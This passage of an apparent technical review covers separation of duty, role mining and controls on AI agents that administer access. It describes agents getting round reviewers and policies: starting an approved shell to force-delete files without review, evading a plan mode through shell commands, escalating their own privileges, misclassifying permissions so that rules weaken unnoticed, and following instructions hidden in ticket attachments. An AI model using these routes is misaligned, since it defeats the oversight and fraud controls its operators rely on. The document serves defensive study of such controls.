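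1. Put the network's points in a row, and give each one a red, a green and a blue branch that all lead on to the next point. A path from one end to the other then chooses a colour for every point. Add a rule that connected points may not use branches of the same colour. A permitted path exists exactly when the network has a 3-colouring.
2. Turn this row into a network of user attributes, with one user at the start and one resource at the end. A command can create a link only if no conflicting link exists. The user can gain access to the resource exactly when a permitted path exists.

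Finding a route to new access is therefore at least as hard as 3-colouring.

They also give an algorithm that avoids trying every set of links. It first lists every link that any command could create and notes which pairs cannot exist together. Extra links never break a path, so the algorithm needs to examine only maximal independent sets, which are sets of compatible links that would conflict with any link added to them. It searches each set for a path that would give somebody new access.

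With n possible links, there are at most 3^(n/3) such sets, which is less than 1.45ⁿ. For 30 links, the limit is 59,049 sets, compared with more than a billion possible combinations. But the number of possible links can grow with the square of the number of users, attributes and resources. A system with 30 of these in total could have up to 900 possible links, which raises the limit to about 10¹⁴³ sets.

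Separation of duty brings the algorithm close to this worst case. If a person can be only one of teacher, student or staff, the three possible links conflict with one another and form a triangle. A collection of separate triangles has the largest possible number of maximal independent sets, because each triangle multiplies the total by three. The purchasing firm's constraints also leave three maximal choices for each employee:

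- Finance alone
- Warehouse, Engineering and Quality
- Accounting, Engineering and Quality

With 50 employees, there would be 3⁵⁰ sets, or about 7 × 10²³. An analyst wouldn't need to check them all for such a simple firm. One employee's roles don't restrict another's, so the analyst could test e2 by checking each person separately. Tan and colleagues have not tried the algorithm on real data. Their definition of safety is also too strict for an access-administration agent, whose job is to give people new access.

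### Safeguards and what they cost

Since predicting every sequence of changes is hard, the direct check before each change is the best starting point. It would refuse to assign Procurement Cover to Carl, and it would refuse Payment Cover too. The check takes little computation for rules like e2, but the system has to process changes one at a time, so a large edit to a widely assigned role delays the tickets behind it. The check can also refuse a harmless sequence because of its order. If Bob is moving from Quality to Finance, the agent must remove the old role before it adds the new one, and Bob may have neither for a while.

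The policy should list permissions as well as roles, because a list of roles doesn't cover a role that doesn't exist yet. Jaeger and Tidswell describe a rule that two conflicting permissions may never belong to the same role. This rule would block Procurement Cover when it is created, earlier than the direct check would, but it would allow Payment Cover, which carries only one of the two permissions. The firm therefore has to check all the permissions each person would hold in total. The drawback is that somebody must add every new way of ordering or paying to the policy, including permissions that let a user obtain other permissions.

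#### Protecting the rules

The policies and constraints should be stored where the agent cannot change them. Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026) showed in *When Answering Is Administering* that checking each decision does not protect the rules over time if the party making the decisions can also change the rules. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) proposes a design in which two people sign every policy and agents cannot write to where the policies are stored.

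Write protection has a gap if the agent supplies information that the rules depend on. *Subjects, Not Authors* (2026) describes an agent that has no administrative rights but writes material that an authorised person then adopts. Comparing the old and new policies reveals nothing if the agent changed only how something is classified. In a firm that uses SoD classes, an agent could suggest putting a new payment permission in the neutral class, which never causes a conflict. Anyone who accepted the suggestion would weaken e2 without editing a rule, so the firm needs to protect the classifications as well.

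Protected rules are slower to correct, and correcting them can cause new problems. *Agenra* (2026) tested revisions to the policies that control agents and found that some blocked legitimate work. Four others passed its check for preserving that work but still allowed forbidden sequences of actions. Whoever approves a new rule therefore has to test whether people can still do their jobs and, separately, whether the rule still prevents what it should.

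#### Capping what the agent can grant

A cap on an agent's permissions limits the damage if another safeguard fails. AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP03 Implement least privilege with dynamic boundaries* recommends giving every agent a maximum set of permissions that still applies even if someone modifies the agent's own policies. Without this cap, an agent that can edit policies could increase its own privileges. In *L3M* (2026), a system for running agents, an agent may pass permissions to the agents it creates but never to itself, and none of its descendants can have more permissions than the original agent received.

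Neither cap would have stopped Procurement Cover, because the agent gave the permissions to Carl rather than holding them itself. The firm would also have to cap what the agent can grant to other people. Even if the agent can't grant the payment permission, it can create a role with the order permission and assign it to Dana, who can already pay. To protect e2 with a cap alone, the firm must therefore stop the agent from granting either permission. To protect e1, the firm can't let the agent grant even the goods permission, because Dana could then confirm deliveries and pay for them while Bob orders goods and logs invoices. A cap this tight would send most purchasing tickets back to a person, so it works better as an addition to the direct check than as a replacement.

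#### Requiring a second party

Jha and colleagues give an example of separation among administrators. A bank has one administrator for loan officers, another for cashiers and a third for basic employee status. Nobody may be both a loan officer and a cashier. To turn a loan officer into a cashier, one administrator has to remove the old role before another can add the new one, so no administrator can make the change alone. If the bank gave all three administrative roles to one agent, that agent could make the change alone, even with every rule unchanged.

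The purchasing firm could similarly let the agent assign roles but allow only people to create or edit them. The agent could then no longer invent Procurement Cover during a ticket. But if somebody had created the role for a good reason months earlier, the agent could still assign it to Carl without breaking a constraint. Dividing the work between administrators doesn't help if neither of them looks at the combination. The approver should therefore see the result of the direct check, including who would hold which permissions, not just a sensible role name.

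The approval must also apply to the exact change that the person read. *L3M* does this by tying a human approval to a fingerprint of the file's contents, so any later edit cancels the approval. Without a similar check, an agent could get approval for a harmless role and add the payment permission afterwards. The second party must also be independent. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) warns that if agents can approve one another, the separation turns into self-approval.

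Requiring a person for every ticket would remove most of the agent's speed. Limiting the requirement to changes in roles, constraints and policies would slow the agent much less, because companies change these far less often than they move people between roles. The delay would affect unusual requests, such as one for a new kind of holiday cover.

Dana's leave didn't require a new role. Once a colleague had taken over Carl's open orders, the agent could have removed Carl from Engineering and added him to Finance, while Bob placed the new orders. That would have satisfied both policies and all three constraints, though it would have left one engineer unable to order anything until Dana came back.

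## What does role mining show about roles and forbidden combinations?

The purchasing firm's roles match its departments because somebody designed them that way. Many companies never designed roles and have instead granted permissions individually over the years. Role mining uses an algorithm to derive roles from those permissions. This takes far less work than asking every department what its people do, and an access-administration agent could repeat it whenever the roles no longer match people's work. But the algorithm starts from the permissions people already hold, including any they should have lost long ago.

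### Splitting one matrix into two

The input is a user-permission matrix, UPA, with a row for each user and a column for each permission. An entry is 1 if the user holds the permission and 0 otherwise. The algorithm looks for two other matrices that together reproduce it: a user-role matrix, UA, and a role-permission matrix, PA. They reproduce UPA exactly if, for every user i and permission j:

UPA[i][j] = ⋁ (UA[i][h] ∧ PA[h][j]), taken over all roles h

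A user holds a permission exactly when at least one of the user's roles includes it. *Role Mining in the Presence of Noise* (Vaidya, Atluri and colleagues, 2010) gives an example with four users and five permissions. Columns p1 to p5 below show UPA, and the last two columns show UA.

| User | p1 | p2 | p3 | p4 | p5 | r1 | r2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| u1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| u2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
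| u3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| u4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

PA has two rows, r1 = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0) and r2 = (0, 0, 1, 0, 1). User u3 has both roles, so u3's row has a 1 wherever r1 or r2 has one.

A solution always exists, because every user could have a personal role, but that would save no work. Researchers therefore usually look for the smallest number of roles, which is an NP-hard problem. *Minimizing the Number of Roles in Bottom-Up Role-Mining using Maximal Biclique Enumeration* (Tripunitara, 2024) describes this problem in terms of bicliques. A biclique is a group of users and a group of permissions in which every user holds every permission. Each role is a biclique, and the task is to cover every 1 in the matrix with as few bicliques as possible. Unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee even a good approximation.

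Real inputs are often easier than the worst case. A biclique is maximal if no other user or permission can be added to it, and there is always a smallest set of roles that contains only maximal bicliques. When an input has few maximal bicliques, Tripunitara lists them all and uses a solver to choose among them. This method found the minimum number of roles for more than half of the inputs in a newer benchmark set.

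### How an accident becomes a role

Suppose the purchasing firm had never designed any roles. Carl can order goods. Dana, Erik and Fay used to order goods too, but they moved to the team that pays for orders, and nobody revoked their old permission.

| User | order | payment |
|---|---|---|
| Carl | 1 | 0 |
| Dana | 1 | 1 |
| Erik | 1 | 1 |
| Fay | 1 | 1 |

Everyone who can pay can also order, so the only maximal biclique that includes payment also includes order. Tripunitara's method would produce one role with only the order permission and another with both permissions. Separate roles for ordering and paying would reproduce the same access with the same number of roles, but the method excludes that pair because a payment-only role isn't maximal.

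Exact mining leaves everyone's permissions unchanged, so the direct check against e1 and e2 gives the same result before and after. The harm comes later, when a new colleague joins the payment team and the agent finds one suitable role, perhaps with a sensible name such as Payments Clerk, that contains a toxic combination. As with Procurement Cover, no SMER constraint can help. The direct check would refuse to assign the role, but then nobody new could make payments until somebody split the role.

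### Can the algorithm recognise mistakes?

Vaidya and colleagues use "noise" to mean wrong entries in the matrix. In their example, u1 wrongly gains p4 and p5, u4 wrongly gains p4, and u3 wrongly loses p1. The smallest set of roles that reproduces this faulty matrix has three roles instead of two, and one of them includes p1 and p4. Anyone who later joins that role will receive p4, which nobody was supposed to have.

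To fix this, they let the roles differ from the matrix by a chosen amount. The algorithm forms candidate roles from the permissions that pairs of users share. It repeatedly picks the candidate that covers the most remaining grants, and stops when the grants left over fall within that amount. It can remove excess permissions by dropping grants, but it never adds grants, so it cannot restore missing permissions.

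Vaidya and colleagues tested this on generated data for 100 and 200 users, each with 200 permissions, adding errors at rates from 1% to 30% of the number of genuine grants. They scored the results with the F-score, which combines the share of reproduced grants that were correct with the share of correct grants that the roles reproduced. At every error rate, the score peaked when the tolerance equalled the error rate. Exact mining got steadily worse as errors increased. But a company doesn't know its error rate, and setting the tolerance too high makes the algorithm discard genuine grants.

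Vaidya and colleagues also ran the algorithm on nine real datasets. In almost all of them, 40% of the roles covered 90% of the grants, and they suggest that an administrator examine the remaining grants individually. They could not tell how many of those grants were mistakes, because nobody had recorded which grants were correct.

The generated errors were random, which makes them easier to find than the one in the purchasing firm, where Dana, Erik and Fay all kept the same permission for the same reason. Their six grants form a solid block, and an algorithm that looks for large blocks will pick it early. It leaves unusual grants until last, and these might include both a mistaken exception for one employee and a proper permission that only the finance director holds.

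Other methods share this weakness to some degree. *Role Mining in the Presence of Noise* leaves the cleaning to the mining algorithm, whereas the doctoral dissertation *Automatic migration to role based access control* proposes cleaning the data before finding roles. Pervaiz, Ghafoor and Aref (2013), in *Role Mining on Relational Data*, report that other researchers obtained more accurate roles by cleaning first. *Role Mining with Probabilistic Models* (2012) assumes that the faulty matrix is a corrupted version of a correct one, and gives each reconstructed grant a confidence score. An agent could send low-scoring grants to a reviewer. But the score measures how well a grant fits the general pattern, so a forbidden pair that a whole team holds could still score well.

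If role mining can be inexact, someone must also decide which errors to accept. *Bi-objective Optimization in Role Mining* (2024) treats a lost permission as an availability problem, since somebody may be unable to work, and defines a security-preserving version of the task in which nobody can gain a permission. This version is the right one for a firm with SoD policies. If the firm's access was safe under e1 and e2 before mining, it will still be safe afterwards, because no group of users will have gained a permission.

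### Adding separation of duty to the algorithm

*An Optimization Model for the Extended Role Mining Problem* (Uzun, Atluri and colleagues, 2011) adds negative assignments, written as −1 in the matrix. A user with a negative assignment to a role cannot use any of that role's permissions, even if another role grants them now or later. In the paper's example, managers normally have all of an auditor's permissions, but a new manager, John, must not. A negative assignment avoids the need to create a special role for him.

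If Carl had a negative assignment to Finance, the payment permission in the agent's new Procurement Cover role would have had no effect for him. But Finance is senior to Employee, so the negative assignment, read literally, would also remove the permissions he shares with every employee. To avoid that, the firm would need a role containing only the payment permission. It would also need a separate negative assignment for every engineer, since each one applies to a single person and e2 applies to everybody.

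Uzun and colleagues tested the method on two real datasets and nine generated ones. On the first real dataset, with 231 users and 79 permissions, the number of roles fell from 22 to 15. On the second, with 46 users and 46 permissions, it fell from 17 to 14. On the generated data, the average reduction ranged from 0% to 8%. The tests included no SoD constraints, so these results measure only compactness. The algorithm put negative assignments wherever they saved a role, whether or not they would prevent fraud there. *Constraint-Aware Role Mining via Extended Boolean Matrix Decomposition* (Lu, Vaidya and colleagues, 2012) develops the same kind of matrix specifically to support constraints such as separation of duty.

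The similarly named *Constrained Role Mining* by Blundo and Cimato (2012) instead limits the number of permissions in a role. The problem is still NP-complete with this limit. On data generated from about 100 known roles, their row-based algorithms recovered essentially all the original roles, while an older method recovered fewer than 20%. But the strictest limit they allow is two permissions per role, so one role could still hold both the order and payment permissions. They say the method would extend easily to mutually exclusive permissions, but they did not test that.

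Blundo and Cimato also describe the nine real datasets on which much of this research depends. HP Labs published them.

| Dataset | Source | Users | Permissions | Most held by one user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthcare | US Veterans Administration | 46 | 46 | 46 |
| Domino | A Lotus Domino server | 79 | 231 | 209 |
| Emea | Similar to Americas | 35 | 3,046 | 554 |
| Firewall 1 | Checkpoint firewalls | 365 | 709 | 617 |
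| Firewall 2 | Checkpoint firewalls | 325 | 590 | 590 |
| Apj | Similar to Americas | 2,044 | 1,164 | 58 |
| Americas large | Cisco firewalls for HP's network | 3,485 | 10,127 | 733 |
| Americas small | Cisco firewalls for HP's network | 3,477 | 1,587 | 310 |
| Customer | An HP customer's IT department | 10,021 | 277 | 25 |

### Mining roles and constraints together

*Role Mining in the Presence of Separation of Duty Constraints* (Sarana, Roy and colleagues, 2015) compares three methods that take a matrix and a list of SSoD policies as input and produce roles, along with SMER constraints that enforce the policies. Two of the methods mine the roles first and add constraints afterwards. The third uses the policies while it forms the roles. If a new role would share some of a policy's permissions with an existing role, this method moves the shared permissions into a separate role. This is close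 to Kuhn's advice to give each sensitive privilege its own role, and it makes the constraints much easier to generate.

Sarana and colleagues started with the nine datasets but dropped Healthcare, Domino and both Firewall datasets, because some sets of users in them held every permission and would violate any policy. For the other five, they used a simulator to generate policies that separated randomly chosen permissions. The policies ranged from requiring two people for two permissions to requiring five people for ten. They tested the policies in batches of 20 or 50 and repeated each test 30 times.

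The combined approach enforced every policy. The other two failed to enforce some, because users already belonged to combinations of roles that the new constraints would forbid. Both were also slow on long policies. On the Americas large dataset, 20 of the shortest policies took 139 seconds and 20 of the longest took 6,164 seconds. The combined approach usually handled long policies much faster but created more roles.

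Sarana and colleagues also tried Li and colleagues' method of generating constraints. It works instantly for the purchasing firm, but on these datasets it had not finished after 24 hours. The slow step is finding every minimal set of roles that carries a policy's permissions, and mined roles overlap so much that there can be enormously many such sets. A company that wants to generate its constraints therefore has a practical reason to keep sensitive permissions in separate roles.

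None of this research measures how often mined roles contain toxic combinations. The real datasets came without SoD policies, and the tests used randomly generated ones. Many of the permissions also control access through a firewall, so nobody can tell from the data which pairs would allow fraud. The four discarded datasets show that some users in real systems have very broad access, but they may be administrators who are meant to have it.

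The tests also provide little evidence about how to repair a toxic combination. Exact mining keeps everyone's permissions unchanged, so it can enforce a policy only if existing access already complies with it. For Dana, Erik and Fay, somebody has to revoke the old permission before the algorithm runs.

Better evidence would need data on both a company's permissions and its actual rules. *Machine Learning in Access Control* (Nobi, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) lists the lack of good datasets from real organisations among the field's main limitations. The bank that Groll and colleagues studied comes closer, since its own staff had defined classes of duties and five of its roles mixed them. This shows that the problem exists in at least one company, but not that role mining caused it.

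### Computing an agent's permissions for each task

A role, whether mined or designed, grants every permission its members might need, which is usually more than a single task requires. Companies accept this for people because reissuing someone's permissions for every task would take too long. But an AI agent's task arrives as text, so software can read it and work out which permissions the agent needs before the agent starts.

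Noyan (2026), in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, proposed such a system in July. The agent receives a permission only if it passes three tests:

- The department's role allows the permission.
- A classifier, which is separate from the agent, predicts from the task description that the task needs it.
- A filter finds no prohibited combination that includes it.

In the July design, the filter did not let an agent both read the company database and communicate externally through email or web requests. If the first two tests allowed such a combination, the filter removed the permission to communicate. This rule targets the "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally.

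The July paper built a dataset for testing the system but did not run the test. A language model wrote 600 tasks for employees of a fictional software company with six departments. In a separate pass, a model labelled each task with the permissions it needed, out of a set of 15. One expert then independently labelled 60 of the tasks. The expert's labels matched the model's with a Cohen's kappa of 0.917, on a scale that corrects for chance and where 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa rose to 0.967 after the same expert reviewed the disagreements and decided which labels were right, so the lower figure is the better measure of independent agreement.

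Building the dataset had a side effect that resembles role mining. At first, 46 tasks needed a permission that the department's role did not allow. Noyan judged most of these tasks realistic, widened several roles, clarified the policy and generated the tasks again, which left three violations. One change allowed web requests for Data and Analytics, whose staff also read the database. The July filter prohibited this pair of permissions, but the later version exempts the department. The exemption may be sensible, since analysts do fetch outside data for their reports. But as in role mining, the rules moved closer to what people were asking for, and a company that lets an agent make such adjustments would need someone to judge each one.

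### How well did it work?

*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, September 2026) trained RoBERTa-large, a small language model that a company can run itself, on 500 of the tasks and tested it on the other 100. For comparison, Claude Haiku 4.5, an older commercial model, received instructions and six examples.

| Result on 100 tasks | RoBERTa-large | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
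|---|---|---|
| Tasks given a permission they did not need | 23% | 42% |
| Tasks denied a permission they needed | 21% | 11% |
| Average precision | 0.897 | 0.842 |

Before the experiments, Noyan set two conditions for real use. Fewer than 10% of tasks could be denied something they needed, and precision had to be at least 0.90. No setting of either model met both conditions.

Noyan's main result is how much access the system removes compared with an agent that holds all 15 permissions, with each permission weighted from 1 to 3 by risk. Department roles alone removed 27.9% of the weighted total, and adding the classifier raised this to 84.4%. This is strong evidence that a role gives an agent far more access than a typical task needs. But wrong refusals also raise the score, so a system that granted nothing would score 100%. With roles and the classifier combined, the system withheld at least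 one needed permission in 23% of the tasks.

The filter for prohibited combinations added nothing to this score. By September it had three rules, with exemptions for departments whose ordinary work needed a prohibited pair. None of the rules applied to any of the 100 tasks once the classifier had narrowed the permissions. Without the exemptions, the filter intervened seven times, and in six of them it removed a permission the task needed.

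Noyan then examined what would happen if an attacker bypassed the classifier, leaving only the department roles and the filter.

| Department | Weighted access removed by the filter | Legitimate tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering | 11.5% | 9 of 150 |
| Data and Analytics | 13.6% | 28 of 90 |
| Security | 11.5% | 20 of 90 |
| Customer Success, Finance, Legal | 0% | 0 of 270 |

Of the 57 blocked tasks, 56 did not need both permissions in the prohibited pair. The filter blocked them because the department's role contained both permissions, regardless of the task. Noyan concludes that a system should check for prohibited pairs when the agent tries to use the second permission, as composition closure does, but did not test this version.

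All the tasks were legitimate, so the study doesn't show how the classifier would perform on a task description written to deceive it. The same six departments appeared in training and testing, and one person wrote the filter's rules from the same policy document that the labelling model had used. A real company's tasks would be messier. For example, an agent investigating a fault may discover halfway through that it needs to read the source code, which nobody could have predicted from the original request.

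The filter also checks each task separately, so an agent could split a prohibited pair across two tasks. Muruaga's system has the same gap between sessions.

For an access-administration agent, this approach would limit the damage from a hijacked task but would not evaluate the grants themselves. None of the 15 permissions in the dataset is an administrative privilege. If the purchasing firm added one for each possible assignment, the agent handling Bob's ticket could receive only the permission to put Bob into Quality. Hidden instructions in an attachment then couldn't make it add somebody to Finance unless they also fooled the classifier. But the ticket requires Bob's assignment to Quality, so the classifier would be right to allow it, and Alice and Bob would still end up with all four permissions.

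## Do two AI agents count as two parties?

Suppose the purchasing firm uses one AI agent to order goods and another to pay for them. Each agent has its own account, and neither account has both permissions, so the firm satisfies e2, the policy that nobody may both order goods and pay for them. But both agents take their tasks from the same program, called an orchestrator. It can assign an order to one agent and the payment to the other, so e2 gives the firm no protection in practice.

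The formulas behind e1 and e2 count users, on the assumption that separate users rarely make the same mistake or join the same fraud. Suppose two reviewers each miss one bad grant in ten. Only one in a hundred will get past both if their misses are unrelated, but it will still be one in ten if they always miss the same ones. People can collude or share blind spots too, but two agents can have far more in common than any two employees.

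### What two agents can share

| Shared | How both can fail at once | How to count them |
|---|---|---|
| Credential | Whoever obtains it can act as either agent, and the log can't tell them apart | One party |
| Orchestrator or operator | One instruction can direct both | One party |
| Context | The same misleading text reaches both | One party for any decision that relies on that text |
| Model | Both tend to make the same mistakes | Two parties, but with less protection than the number suggests |

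Alice also takes direction from her employer, but she can refuse to confirm a delivery that never came. Tomašev and colleagues warn that training AI agents to be agreeable and follow instructions may make them reluctant to challenge or reject requests from people or other agents, so a firm shouldn't count on the payment agent to object.

Running two agents on the same model makes them more likely to fail in the same way, but it does not give anyone control over either agent. Researchers have to measure how much more likely these shared failures are.

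### Counting by control

The firm can repair e2 by counting groups of principals under common control. For any party c, let ctrl(c) contain c itself and every principal that c can direct, either personally or through another principal. Directing an agent includes writing its instructions, assigning its tasks and using its credentials. The permissions within c's reach are then:

reach(c) = ⋃ perms(u), taken over all u in ctrl(c)

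A state is safe under ssod({p1, ..., pn}, k) if no k−1 parties together have all n permissions within reach. For e2, that means checking one party at a time:

| Arrangement | e2, counting accounts | e2, counting control |
|---|---|---|
| One orchestrator runs the ordering and payment agents | Safe | Unsafe: the orchestrator reaches both permissions |
| Two teams each run one agent, and neither can direct the other's | Safe | Safe |
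| An agent orders and Dana pays | Safe | Safe, if nobody who directs the agent can also pay |
| Carl, who can order, may instruct the payment agent | Safe | Unsafe: Carl reaches both permissions |

The direct check needs no new algorithm, because the software can treat each party as a user who holds every permission within its reach. But it needs a record of who controls which agent, and it has to run again whenever that record changes. Moving the payment agent to a different orchestrator could break e2 even if no one gains a permission. An access-administration agent that can reset other agents' credentials also controls those agents, even if it cannot order or pay itself.

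The firm also has to decide whom to trust. Whoever runs the platform that hosts the agents can probably direct all of them, so the check has to exclude that person, as Harrison and colleagues' safety test excludes trusted owners. The firm then needs another safeguard against that person.

Narrowing an agent's permissions when it delegates, as Muruaga's system does, limits what a sub-agent can do but doesn't make it a separate party.

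### AuthorityLens

In *AuthorityLens*, Chen, Jing and colleagues (2026) start from a working agent system and determine how many parties each task actually needs. They list outcomes that matter, such as reading a file of credentials, and look for each *minimal sufficient coalition*, a group of principals who can bring about the outcome together but not if any member drops out.

In their example, a bank's case handler wants to compensate a client. If the handler has no access to payments, no coalition exists. If the handler can pay directly, the handler alone is a coalition. If a payment reviewer has to approve, the only coalition is the handler and the reviewer together.

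Two measures describe the whole system:

- *System authority* is the share of the listed outcomes that at least one coalition can bring about.
- *Authority separation* is the size of the smallest coalition for each achievable outcome, averaged over those outcomes.

Giving the case handler direct access to payments raises system authority. Adding the reviewer then raises authority separation. An outcome satisfies a requirement for k parties exactly when the smallest coalition that can produce it has at least k members. The smallest coalition matters because a strict approval route does not protect against an outcome that can be reached by an easier route.

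Chen and colleagues applied this to 599 outcomes, 57 of them concerning identity and access. They tested 13 configurations of three coding agents: OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI and the open-source OpenCode. They did this by inspecting the source code and running controlled experiments with synthetic data and credentials. They supplied the approvals themselves, so the results show where a system needs an approval, but not how carefully anyone would give it.

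| Configuration | One principal | Two | Three | Not achievable | Authority separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, Ask or Auto | 318 | 279 | 0 | 2 | 1.467 |
| Codex, Full Access | 599 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.000 |
| OpenCode, Build or Plan | 537 | 0 | 0 | 62 | 1.000 |
| Gemini, Default | 79 | 473 | 0 | 47 | 1.857 |
| Gemini, Default with model review | 11 | 68 | 473 | 47 | 2.837 |
| Gemini, Auto-edit | 170 | 382 | 0 | 47 | 1.692 |
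| Gemini, Auto-edit with model review | 11 | 159 | 382 | 47 | 2.672 |
| Gemini, Yolo | 545 | 7 | 0 | 47 | 1.013 |
| Gemini, Yolo with model review | 11 | 534 | 7 | 47 | 1.993 |
| Gemini, Plan | 69 | 7 | 0 | 523 | 1.092 |
| Gemini, Plan with model review | 11 | 58 | 7 | 523 | 1.947 |

In Codex's two approval modes, 279 of the 597 achievable outcomes need two principals: the assistant that does the work, and either the user (in Ask mode) or an AI reviewer called Guardian (in Auto mode). Full Access adds only two outcomes, and its main effect is to let the assistant achieve those 279 alone.

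OpenCode's Plan mode stops the main agent from editing files with the built-in editor, but the agent can still edit them through shell commands, and it can delegate to other agents. Plan mode therefore allows the same 537 outcomes as the ordinary Build mode, and a single principal can still achieve each of them. Gemini's Plan mode removes the shell, and the number of achievable outcomes falls from 552 to 76.

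The same weakness can let an assistant act without its reviewer. Codex checks for commands that force-delete files, but the assistant can start an approved shell and type the command there, where Codex doesn't check again. The assistant can then delete files inside the workspace without the reviewer, though a sandbox still blocks it from deleting files outside the workspace without approval. OpenCode has a similar gap and no sandbox, so its assistant can delete outside files alone. Chen and colleagues reported both problems privately in September 2026.

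For the purchasing firm, the equivalent of the sandbox is the direct check, provided that it covers every route to a permission.

### Replicating authority and separating it

Adding an agent to a system can have two opposite effects. Chen and colleagues call it *replication* when the new agent can do alone what another agent could already do alone, as with a second payment agent that has the same role. They call it *separation* when the new agent's participation becomes necessary, as with an agent that must approve each payment.

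They tell the two apart by scoring each principal. For every outcome, a principal scores 1 if it can act alone, 1/2 if its smallest coalition has two members, 1/3 if it has three, and 0 if it belongs to no coalition. Its *principal authority* is the average over all 599 outcomes. In Codex's Ask mode, the assistant can act alone on 318 outcomes and in a coalition of two on 279, so it scores (318 + 279/2) / 599, or 0.764.

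When that assistant creates further assistants, each of them also scores 0.764 and the original's score stays the same, which indicates replication. OpenCode's Explore agent scores 0.896, the same as the main agent, even though its only job is to look through code. Separation lowers the original agent's score. In Gemini's Yolo mode, which asks the user for almost nothing, adding the AI reviewer reduces the assistant's score from 0.916 to 0.468, and the reviewer scores 0.450.

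A reviewing agent can both approve actions and take them itself. Codex's Guardian approves 279 outcomes, but it can also bring about 134 by itself, most of which involve reading data. A firm that adds a reviewing agent should check what the agent can do besides review.

These scores count every reviewer as a separate principal, however independent or careful it is. Ask and Auto therefore get identical results, although a person reviews in one and a model in the other. The results change for both modes if parties are counted by who controls them. In Ask mode, the user both directs the assistant and approves its requests. The user's review can catch the assistant's mistakes, but a dishonest user would approve the fraud, so when the threat is fraud, all 597 outcomes need only one party. In Auto mode, anyone who can switch Codex to Full Access can remove the reviewer. A purchase involves two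 parties in the sense of e2 only if the approver is someone who doesn't direct the agent.

### Do different models make different mistakes?

Two agents under separate control may still fail together if their models make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, when both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on another, the figures were 42% and 13%. Agreement was higher between models from the same company, and also between accurate models from different companies. A firm that picks the two best models available may therefore get two that tend to make the same mistakes.

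Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, converted this overlap into a number of independent votes. Nine models from seven families judged whether one statement followed from another, on 1,000 items that 100 people had also labelled. Kohli calculated the average correlation φ between the models' errors and applied a formula from survey sampling:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k−1)φ)

With k = 9 and φ = 0.391, nine models are worth 2.18 independent votes. Two further datasets gave 2.35 and 2.48, and estimates for human panels ranged from 4.0 to 5.8. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% expected for independent judges. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) found that 32 models were worth only about two independent votes by the same measure.

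Correlated errors reduce the benefit of adding a second reviewer. If two reviewers each miss 10% of bad grants and their errors have a correlation of 0.39, both will miss about 4.5%, compared with 1% if their errors were independent. This calculation is only an illustration, because none of these studies tested models on access requests.

The evidence on model families is mixed:

| Study | Error correlation, same family | Different families | Two reviewers' effective votes, same family | Different families |
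|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | about 0.44 | 0.39 | 1.39 | 1.44 |
| *SynthAVE* (2026), on labelling products for online shops | 0.53 | 0.34 | 1.31 | 1.49 |

The last two columns apply Kohli's formula to a pair. In Kohli's data, pairing models from different families gains almost nothing, and the three most correlated pairs all came from different families. It gains more in *SynthAVE*. A reviewer from the same family may also be biased. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) found in *Who Judges Matters* that four families of open-weight models each favoured their own family's output, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points.

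A company would do better to measure which models fail together than to rely on brand names. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) used a compression program to measure the similarity between 38 models' answers to open-ended prompts. Pairs with less similar answers also made fewer of the same errors on ten unrelated benchmarks. On a scale where 0 means chance, correlated failure was 0.167 for the most similar pairs and 0.086 for the least similar. The link was modest, and even the least similar pairs failed together more often than chance.

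Most of these studies concern voting, in which a correct minority loses. Separation of duty requires every party to approve, so one correct refusal is enough to block a request. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) illustrates the difference with a legal test. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average, and a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. Yet at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions. A veto makes better use of one reviewer who disagrees, but it also lets any reviewer block a legitimate request by mistake.

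### How to make an AI reviewer more useful

Giving the reviewer a separate context from the agent's may matter as much as using a different model. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, asked ten models to judge code and other actions, sometimes in a new conversation and sometimes straight after the model had produced them. Models judged an action more leniently when it appeared in their own earlier turn. In one setting, they were five times as likely to approve code that followed a malicious instruction. Merely telling a model that it had written the code had little effect. An agent that checks its own grant at the end of a ticket is therefore a poor reviewer, and a new session with the same model should be better.

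*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested both kinds of separation, a new session and a different model, on 30 pieces of code and text containing 150 planted errors. Reviewing in a new session instead of the original conversation made no significant difference. But one new-session review by the original model plus one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7% of the errors, compared with 42.7% for two new-session reviews by the original model. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did almost as well as the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than from using a different model. A cheaper model from another company was no better than the original model reviewing its own work. The study was small, and Song could not check the original model's reviews against its raw output.

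Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has an "auto mode" in which a classifier, itself a language model, allows or blocks risky actions in place of the user. According to *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the files and web pages the agent has read. This design keeps the agent from talking the classifier into a bad decision and keeps instructions hidden in a document from reaching the classifier directly.

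In a sub-agent's session, the orchestrator's instruction appears where a user's message would, so any delegated task looks authorised. The classifier therefore also checks the task when the orchestrator delegates it. An access-administration agent that accepts tickets from other agents would need a similar check on who originally made the request.

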